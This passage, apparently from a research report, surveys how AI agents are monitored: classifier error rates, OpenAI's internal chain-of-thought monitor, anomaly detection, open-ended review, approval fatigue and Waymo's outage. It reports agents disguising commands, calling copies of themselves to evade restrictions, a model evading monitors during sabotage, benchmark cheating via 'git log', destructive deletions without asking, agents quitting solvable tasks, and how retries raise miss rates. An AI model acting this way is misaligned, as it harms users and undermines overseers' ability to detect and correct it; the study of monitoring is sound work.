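By the same logic, the classifier should have blocked the deletion of the sales exports, since the engineer asked for free space and never mentioned that folder. But it could also have treated the request as permission. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the code's shared history. Anthropic has tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

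### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent did more than the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate, overreaching actions | Miss rate, sending data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
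| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but increases the number of harmful actions that get through. The estimate of the false alarm rate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so its interval is wider, from roughly 9% to 30%.

The 52 cases may also be easier than average. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate comes from one company's staff. By default, the classifier trusts only the code project the user is working in, so it may block more harmless actions at a company that uses many outside services and hasn't listed them as trusted.

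A newer figure comes from the experiment with professional testers described earlier, in which the classifier missed 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands. This doesn't show that the classifier has improved, because the commands in that experiment were blatant, whereas overreaching actions tend to look like sensible problem-solving.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent stops and leaves the decision to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is available, the session ends.

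This means a false alarm usually causes only one retry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the storage-server agent would trigger about one false alarm over 300 actions, and an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to trigger 20.

An agent that retries also gets more chances to get past the classifier. If it tries three versions of a harmful action, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83^3, or 43%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will probably block a similar one. But the 17% miss rate for a single action may still understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

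Agents that create other agents need extra checks. The second agent sees an instruction from the first as a request from the user, so the task seems authorised even if no person asked for it. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over. It also checks the second agent's actions before the results come back, in case hostile content has taken control of it. Anthropic doesn't present any of this as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

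### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. In the first half of 2026, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time, to read each agent's full record, including the chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every 36 seconds takes 50 actions in that time, so this kind of review can limit an ongoing problem but can't prevent its first steps.

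The monitor found agents that encoded commands to disguise them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent that had been asked "What is the time" hundreds of times began to reply with its own instructions, including one to delete the folder that holds the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this was closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation. Monitoring can catch cases like this that testing would probably miss, because a tester would be unlikely to think of asking for the time that often.

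OpenAI attributed most of the misbehaviour to agents being too eager to finish their tasks, and found no sabotage or scheming in real use. The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because employees can report only what they notice. Using a company's best model to monitor copies of itself is also risky, because a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI's researchers reduced this risk by having several monitors, including some older models, read each record.

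By October, the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

OpenAI has also widened the monitor's coverage during the year. The early version covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, where unusual behaviour may be most likely. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described monitoring full records of all internal development and use of Astra and similar models. OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which required significant computing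 power. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 18 the company monitored most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools.

Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers found gaps in the system as it stood on July 21.

OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning, while Anthropic's classifier deliberately leaves it out. Reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, but it can also mislead the monitor or omit the important part. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded while committing sabotage. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary,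 because a check on actions can still catch a model that hides its reasoning.

Alert counts can be hard to interpret because a model may receive fewer flags either by misbehaving less or by leaving fewer traces when it misbehaves. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but a company shouldn't rely on the count alone.

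### A million actions a day

When harmful actions are rare, most alerts can be false even if the false alarm rate is only 0.4%. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has the same error rates as Anthropic's two-stage classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
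| Harmless actions | about 4,000 | about 995,900 | 999,900 |

The share of alerts that are true is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. Here it comes to about 2%, or one alert in 49. If a person spends two minutes on each of the 4,083 alerts, the work takes 136 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 17 people.

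Reviewing only the alerts may still be worthwhile. At $20 a review, as in the earlier examples, the company pays about $82,000 a day, or roughly $1,000 for each true alert, whereas reviewing all million actions would cost $20 million.

Using the first stage alone would catch about 93 harmful actions instead of 83, but it would also raise about 85,000 false alarms, which would take more than 2,800 hours a day to review. Adding the second stage lets through about ten more harmful actions and saves about 2,700 hours of review a day. That tradeoff is probably good for most coding mistakes, but it would be bad if each missed action could destroy a company.

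For half of the alerts to be true at the same catch rate, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.008%, almost 50 times lower. Adding another screening step would be easier. If a more thorough monitor re-examined the 4,083 alerts, kept 90% of the true ones and dismissed 90% of the false ones, about 75 true and 400 false alerts would remain. Two people could review those in a day. This assumes the thorough monitor can distinguish cases that the classifier couldn't. If both make the same errors about the user's consent, the thorough monitor would dismiss fewer false alerts, more true ones, or both.

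The example also assumes that a person reviews every alert. Anthropic avoids most of that work by returning blocked actions to the agent. But if the agent then does something else, a true alert may go unreviewed, so the company can miss a pattern that would justify a new rule. Reading a sample of perhaps 100 blocked actions each day would take a little over three hours and recover some of the missed information.

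These results could change a lot depending on the number of harmful actions, which the company doesn't know. If there were 1,000 a day instead of 100, about one alert in six would be true. If there were 10, about one alert in 480 would be true, and reviewers could go days without seeing a serious case.

### Six kinds of monitoring

The error rates above cover harmful actions by agents, but an organisation may need to watch for other problems. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues derived six kinds of monitoring from the workshops and papers. The examples in the table apply them to the agent that pays invoices.

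| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The agent misreads more invoices than last month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Payments are late because a server keeps failing |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Staff can't tell why the agent held a payment |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Emails with false bank details reach the agent |
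| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | The agent pays a company that is under sanctions |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Small suppliers wait longer for their money than large ones |

A system can look healthy on one kind of monitoring while failing on another. When the agent deleted the sales exports, every command succeeded and the server gained 300 gigabytes of free space, so an operational monitor would have shown no problem. To detect the damage to its records, the company needed to check whether the agent was still doing what its users intended.

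Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the research papers, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. For example, workshop participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, which a log of the agent's commands won't show.

### What gets in the way

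The obstacles practitioners named affect every step from the record to the new rule. Logs are often scattered across systems, and some employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Logs may also contain personal data that the organisation can't legally share without consent. A fuller record makes monitoring easier but puts more private information at risk.

Participants often didn't know what to measure, and said there were no trusted standards for methods or tools. A ready-made tool is hard to build because a good measure for one use may be meaningless for another. For example, the share of payments to new accounts is a useful warning sign for the invoice agent but meaningless for an agent that edits code.

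Some organisations didn't know how to respond to an alert. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Other organisations had trouble hiring qualified people or keeping human review going as the number of users grew. Organisations also have little incentive to report incidents publicly, and incident databases use different criteria, so a company may have to discover for itself a failure that another has already dealt with.

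Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. Workshop participants added that customers may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, which gives a vendor under competitive pressure a reason to leave it out.

Rao and colleagues collected these views without measuring how many organisations face each obstacle or how serious it is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, when the best models had time horizons of roughly an hour. Agents now work for longer and produce far more to read, so cost and staffing problems have probably become worse, although cheaper models may have offset part of the increase.

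Another obstacle is that organisations seldom have reliable labels for what their systems did in real use. A company can count false alarms by reviewing its alerts, but the actions its monitor missed are among those nobody reviewed. In the example of a million actions a day, the monitor missed 17 of the almost 996,000 actions it didn't flag, or about one in 59,000. Checking 1,000 random unflagged actions a day would take 33 hours of work daily and find a missed one about every two months. For known kinds of harm, the company would learn much more about what its monitor misses by planting examples, as it could to test its human reviewers.

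## Detecting harmful behaviour that nobody has specified

Nobody can write a rule against a kind of harm they have not imagined, or plant an example of it. A monitor built from past failures therefore tends to detect more failures of the same kinds, while a new kind can pass as normal work.

Some coding agents cheated on SWE-bench, a test of whether they can fix real software faults, by using the common command "git log" to look through a project's saved history and copy the official fix. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which called it "a routine investigation step". The model identified the cheating only after the researchers gave it the report describing the problem.

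More examples of known failures don't solve the problem of detecting harm that nobody has specified. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, built a collection of more than 60,000 agent runs, half of them with an error that the researchers had inserted, and trained a detector on most of it. The errors were of three kinds: failing the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped. But an agent that opens a new bank account to get around a transfer limit may complete its task quickly and stop on time, and so fit none of the three.

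An organisation can instead look for unusual sessions, ask an open question about whether the agent did what its user wanted, or collect reports from people who notice harm.

### Scoring how unusual a session is

Anomaly detection needs examples only of ordinary behaviour. The organisation collects reference sessions that it believes went well, and a program scores each one by how far it departs from the typical session. The score might depend on which tools the agent used, in what order, or how many files it changed. The program then scores each new session in the same way and compares it with the reference sessions:

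p = (1 + number of reference sessions scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference sessions. If n is 999 and 4 of those sessions score at least as high as the new session, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain why this value can be used to set the rate of false alarms. If a new ordinary session comes from the same population as the reference sessions, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. A company that flags every session with a p of 0.01 or less will therefore wrongly flag about 500 of every 50,000 ordinary sessions, even if its scoring method is crude.

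A p of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of ordinary sessions would look at least as unusual, not that the session has a 99.5% chance of being harmful. The guarantee covers only false alarms. A score unrelated to harm, such as the number of vowels in the user's name, would meet it but catch almost no harmful sessions.

The 1% rate is also an average over all the reference sets a company might have collected, as Bates and colleagues point out, and the company has only one. With 999 reference sessions, the true false alarm rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of possible sets, which means 240 to 850 false alarms in 50,000 sessions. A larger reference set narrows the range.

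### When ordinary use changes

The guarantee fails if new ordinary sessions no longer resemble the reference sessions. Suppose a shop collects its reference sessions in spring, and in December its agent handles many gift orders and returns. If 5% of ordinary December sessions score above the spring threshold, the shop gets 2,500 false alarms in 50,000 sessions instead of 500. The formula still produces values of p, but they no longer reliably indicate the false alarm rate.

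Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a program that detects changes by comparing a classifier's latest scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It detected 87% of the changes Leong introduced, which were easy to detect because most of them replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. On varied traffic like that of a real service, the program raised 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. Leong also notes that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until somebody supplies correct labels, which may take weeks.

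A change in the data sometimes produces an obvious symptom. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes a program that normally proposes a short set of plausible answers. When the data changed, it proposed none in at least 96% of cases, which an operator could see without knowing the correct answers. But *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that even a drastic change can leave the values of p looking normal, so a normal spread doesn't prove that the reference is still valid.

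If the shop knows how its sessions have changed, it can correct for the difference by weighting the reference data, as *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) does. If returns are three times as common in December as in spring, for example, the shop could give each return in its reference set roughly three times the weight. Weighting doesn't help with a change that nobody has noticed or measured.

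Ordinary behaviour can also change while users' requests stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a guarantee based on a model answering alone fails when the model can read other agents' answers. A company would have the same problem if it collected reference sessions from agents working alone and then put those agents in teams. Vaid found that agents in teams may copy one another's cheating.

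### Anomaly detectors tested on agents

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small model on 5,752 good runs, including banking and telephone-service tasks. The model learned which steps suit each task and which steps tend to follow one another. Advani then had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into other good runs, such as a search for new apps while the agent was changing a phone contract.

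The detector caught about 91% of the altered runs, and its reported results imply a false alarm rate of about 5%. It took 32 milliseconds per run, while the language models that Advani tested for comparison took more than half a second. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps of a run did much worse, because one bad step hardly changes the average.

These results are weaker evidence about novel harm than they seem. Advani set the detector's threshold using errors that GPT-5 had inserted in the same way as the test errors, so the detector was not tested on an unknown kind of error. On outside data, it caught 86% of 3,802 flawed runs from a security test and 92% of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Neither set included any good runs, so the false alarm rate there is unknown. The detector also performed worse on runs of more than ten steps, and the agent on the storage server took 300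 steps.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that fail without a crash or error code. Their agent, built on the older model Llama 3.1, served simulated airline and shop customers and succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs. They built a reference from only the successful runs. For each run, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before each action and scored the run by its most unusual step.

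The table shows how often each method would rank a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the monitor used | Failed run ranked higher |
|---|---|
| The model's activations | 79% |
| The number of steps | 72% |
| The length of the transcript | 64% |
| The text of the run | 55% |
| Another language model's verdict | 43% |

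Activations did best, but counting steps came fairly close. The language model that gave verdicts was small (Mistral 24B), so a current model might do better. For failures that also had no tool error, the figure for activations was only 62%.

In reported results, the activation monitor catches about 63% of failures at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs. At those rates, a quarter of its alerts are correct if 5% of runs fail, but only 6% are correct if 1% fail. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

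The study also shows how easily a reference goes out of date. Changing the model that played the customer lowered the figure for text from 81% to 55%, although the agent was the same. The figure for activations barely changed. But a reference made of activations doesn't work for a different agent, so a company would have to rebuild the reference whenever it adopted a new model.

### Asking whether the agent did what its user wanted

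In open-ended review, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's record and assesses whether the agent's conduct fits what the user wanted, without needing a list of failures. If an agent asked to "free up space" deleted 300 gigabytes of sales exports, the model could assess whether the request justified the deletion, even if no rule mentioned old spreadsheets.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used this approach on past ChatGPT conversations. Reviewing models searched for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, checked whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause this, and grouped the problems into themes. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's published rules for its models when the user's mood worsened.

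One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user lost data. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. No single offer was a problem, but the repetition was, and few people would think to write a rule against it.

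More capable models were better reviewers, with GPT-5 outperforming o3 and o3 outperforming o1. This suggests that open-ended review will improve as models do, although OpenAI tested it on a set with an unusually high share of problems.

The user's mood is a useful but incomplete clue. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 conversations show a worsening mood, and that 2% of these and 1% of the others contain a rule violation. Reviewing only the 10,000 conversations with a worsening mood could uncover at most 200 violations and would miss 900. An agent that works alone for three hours may also get no reaction from the user until it has finished.

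Without such a clue, the review depends on the model detecting the problem, and Opus 4.6 failed to detect it when shown "git log". A more specific question, such as whether the agent had worked out the fix itself, might have helped, but somebody would first have had to think of it.

### Comparing groups of sessions

Software can also group similar actions so that a person can spot a pattern that no rule describes. Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built, does this in several steps:

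1. It splits each run into single actions.
2. A language model describes each action and its likely purpose in two short lines, leaving out names specific to the project.
3. The tool places the descriptions on a map, with similar actions close together.
4. It highlights the areas where one group of runs, such as those of a particular model, has many more actions than the others.
5. A person reads a few actions from those areas and decides whether they are a problem.

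The researchers used Hodoscope on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the testers have removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it searched the project's history. The history still contained the original code, a flaw nobody had reported before, and the model was copying it. With the history removed, the model's score fell from 50% to 19%, and those of four other models fell by about 12 percentage points each.

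Hodoscope can also greatly reduce how much a reviewer has to read. In tests on Commit0 and two known cases of cheating, a reviewer who followed its suggested order would have reached the first bad action after reading an average of 1, 3 and 4 actions respectively, compared with 6, 29 and 91 in random order. Looking only for actions unlike those of other models worked less well, and in one test was worse than reading at random. The cheating models cheated often, so their cheating formed a dense cluster instead of a few outliers.

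This method needs a suitable comparison, so it would miss cheating that every model does equally often. It would also miss something terrible that one agent does only once, because a single act doesn't form a cluster.

Grouping sessions can also reveal harm that no single session contains. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to group conversations with its chatbot by topic. The tool found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. Anthropic also used the tool to look for unexpected problems after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. According to *Clio*, the tool can't find a single extreme case or prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

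A company can give an ordinary monitor examples of newly discovered misbehaviour, but this may make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several monitors already instructed to look for cheating. At a false alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 36% to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular patterns. A company should therefore retest a monitor after adding each new example, including on kinds of misbehaviour that the example doesn't mention.

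### Reports from users, staff and other organisations

People can report harm that no program flagged. The accountant reported that the sales exports were missing, though three weeks too late to stop the deletion. Sheahan says the mistake in the Excel macro would have been hard to detect without the user's complaint, because the code did what ChatGPT designed it to do. In such cases, the person affected has information that isn't in the agent's record.

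Reports from affected people are best at detecting harm that many people suffer and notice. If each affected customer independently has a 2% chance of reporting a problem, the chance of at least one report is 98% with 200 affected customers but only 2% with one. People also can't report harm they don't know about, and a company whose agent scores well by cheating has no reason to report it.

Staff reports may add little where a good monitor already reads everything. OpenAI's internal monitor caught everything that employees reported and also raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations in five months, many of them deliberate tests, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. But customers and job applicants, unlike employees who use coding agents, may suffer harm that never appears in a coding record.

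Incident reports from other organisations can reveal kinds of failure that a company didn't know to look for. After Opus 4.6 received the report about SWE-bench, it recognised the cheating it had just called routine. A company could give such reports to its own monitor and search its old records for similar cases. This requires organisations to publish the details of their incidents, which they have little incentive to do.

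### Harm that still gets through

Each method fails in different cases, which is a reason to combine them.

| Case | Anomaly detection | Open-ended review | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts writing its notes in Portuguese, which is harmless | Raises a false alarm | Probably dismisses it | None, because nobody is harmed |
| An agent deletes the sales exports during a routine clean-up | May give a low score | May treat the request as permission | One, after three weeks |
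| An agent orders slightly more stock every week | Misses it if the reference is always recent | Finds each order reasonable | Likely once the warehouse is full |
| Many accounts each do a small part of something harmful | Gives each session a low score | Misses it unless it groups sessions | Unlikely, because each person sees only one part |

Anomaly detectors can flag harmless novelty, which is a particular problem with agents because they are supposed to adapt to new situations. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes a second layer of monitoring. A detector first flags unfamiliar input, and other software then shows a human operator how the agent is responding. In the paper's example, an agent watches for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen. The detector flags a pressure reading unlike any in the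 training data. The operator reads the agent's reasoning, sees that the agent has recognised a possible leak and taken a cautious step, and lets it continue.

Flehmig and colleagues haven't tested this design. It relies on an explanation that may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and on an operator who has time to read it. They accept that it is unsuitable when someone must decide immediately, which could be the case in a fast hydrogen leak.

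Slow drift is hard to detect without also flagging normal changes. Suppose a purchasing agent orders 100 crates in the first week and 2% more each week after that. A year later it orders 280. If the company compares each order with those of the previous month, no order looks unusual, because the reference grows along with the orders. A fixed reference from the first month would reveal the growth within a few months, but would also raise false alarms about seasonal changes.

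The company can keep both a recent reference and a fixed one. The recent reference detects sudden changes with fewer false alarms, and a monthly comparison with the fixed one shows how far ordinary behaviour has moved. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proposes a way to adapt automatically to changing data. No such method can determine whether a change is good for the company, so a person has to check whether anyone is buying the 280 crates.

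### Should an agent stop when a situation is unfamiliar?

An agent meets an unfamiliar situation before any monitor or person does, so it could in principle stop before causing harm. The argument that it should do so has four premises:

1. Tests provide the least evidence about how an agent will behave in unfamiliar situations.
2. A person can often find out what the agent should do.
3. Stopping to ask costs less than the harm it prevents.
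4. The agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

The last premise has the least support. Sheahan describes a user who felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, based on out-of-date sources. When the user objected, it repeated its answer several times and never asked when or where the user had felt the shaking. ChatGPT also asked no questions about the ambiguous Excel request. OpenAI selected these cases because they went wrong, so they don't show how often models fail to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju provide more systematic evidence that most models overrated their own accuracy, but it concerns familiar kinds of prediction.

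There is some evidence on the other side. In Naagarajan and Streif's study, activations differed between failed and successful runs even though the agent's replies sounded fluent. The model therefore contained some information about its failures, but an outside program extracted it, so this doesn't show that the agent could have used it to stop. Claude Opus 5.5 reliably reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments, but its instructions had told it to report such problems, so it didn't have to work out for itself that it should.

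Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. In 530 of the 596 failed runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task, often by handing the customer over to a person. That agent was weak by current standards, but the result shows why how often an agent asks for help is a poor measure of its caution. An agent that stopped at 1% of ordinary actions would interrupt the storage-server job about three times.

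An agent that recognised every unfamiliar situation would still miss some novel harm, because such harm can arise in familiar situations. A full server is familiar, and so is a falling stock level that prompts 500 purchasing agents to order early. The testers hadn't expected anyone to use "git log" to copy the answers, but an agent would have no reason to find the command strange, because it is one of the most common in programming.

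An organisation can test whether its own agent stops when it meets a situation that its instructions don't cover. It could build 100 of these situations, such as a supplier asking for payment in a new currency, and mix them with 1,000 ordinary ones. The share of unfamiliar situations in which the agent stops is comparable to a catch rate, and the share of ordinary ones in which it stops is comparable to a false alarm rate. As with planted errors, the agent may do worse on situations that nobody thought to include.

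A narrower instruction may be more reliable. Whether a situation is unfamiliar is a vague question, but an agent can usually look up who uses a folder. If it can't find out, it can ask or choose a reversible action. ChatGPT could have written a macro that moved the Excel rows to another sheet, which would have protected the user's data even if it never noticed that the request was ambiguous.

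## How growing autonomy strains human attention

When an agent asks before deleting an unfamiliar folder, safety depends on the judgment of the person who answers. As agents take on longer jobs and people run more of them, the number of questions grows, but people have no more time to answer them carefully. Many respond by giving agents more autonomy.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

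Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it 750 times, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something needs correcting.

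The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. The typical turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in every thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' habits and ambitions contributed as well as the models' abilities. These longest turns got somewhat shorter from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

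People were less involved when agents worked on harder tasks. For agents built by Anthropic's business customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

These figures don't prove that experience makes people loosen control, because people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are heavy users and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may only reflect when people found the setting for automatic approval. A higher rate of interruption also doesn't mean that users catch more harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of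 interruptions), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some time bypassed or silenced permission checks. Anthropic also found that about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking for permission, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any Python script to run, and therefore almost any action. Users who wrote such a rule may have thought they were approving one familiar tool.

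According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people who switch on automatic approval accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

### More requests than anyone can read

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If the agent asked for approval every two minutes, the average user would get 600 requests a week, nearly all of them harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as such requests pile up.

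In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan models this decline with a simple formula:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, n is the number of reviews they have done so far, and C is the number they can do before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 0.5 at the 50th and a minimum of 0.2 at the 65th.

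Turan combined this imaginary reviewer with a real program that scored 125 actions of the kind coding agents take. The program escalated every action that scored above a threshold and let the rest run. The fewest dangerous actions get through at an intermediate threshold, because a high one lets dangerous actions run without review and a low one sends them to a reviewer who is too tired to notice them.

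| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the program escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, escalating everything was worse than escalating at the best rate. The levels are high partly because Turan chose hard cases and judged about two thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work.

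The same formula gives a rough estimate for the engineer with the storage server. If a single harmful action is equally likely to be anywhere among 300 requests, and C is 25, the engineer catches it about 32% of the time. Suppose instead that a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, and the engineer reviews only what it flags, including about 15 false alarms, plus the six actions on the approval list. The engineer never gets tired, and so catches 80% of harmful actions. If even a fresh engineer would catch only 60% of the harmful actions they see, the rates fall to 19% and 48%, but the shorter queue still does much better.

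Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, so the finding that too many escalations can reduce safety follows from that assumption. The formula also leaves out breaks and assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect. The testers who approved commands in Anthropic's experiment did catch fewer dangerous ones late in a session, but they caught only about 17% even at the beginning. In Yan's experiment, people who received fewer requests made no better decisions, which is another reason for caution. The model explains how adding reviews could make oversight worse. To find the point at which it does, an organisation would have to plant errors at different times in its own reviewers' day and compare the catch rates.

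### When every car asks at once

Fatigue builds up over hours. A queue can overwhelm fresh and attentive staff within minutes if many machines need help for the same reason.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, though, the car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before going.

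Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some had other causes, such as the general congestion, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. But SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

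The cars could mostly handle the junctions on their own. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. In an invented example, 70 assistants serve 800 cars, and each assistant can answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once an hour, so the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute, roughly a tenth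 of what they can handle. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark junction after every three minutes of driving and asks for help. The assistants can no longer keep up, and each car waits nearly three minutes at every junction.

Waiting is a cautious choice for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of waiting cars block the road and one another. Smith speculates in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests may have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. A system that treats each car separately may also struggle to clear a jam where one particular car has to move first.

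Waymo says it set up the confirmations out of caution in its early days and is now adapting them to a larger fleet. An alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that Waymo can now tell its cars about a regional power cut, so that they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo thus dealt with the overload partly by removing the human check, which is reasonable for dark signals, given how many the cars crossed safely. But both changes concern only dark signals, and a flood or an evacuation could produce a surge of different requests.

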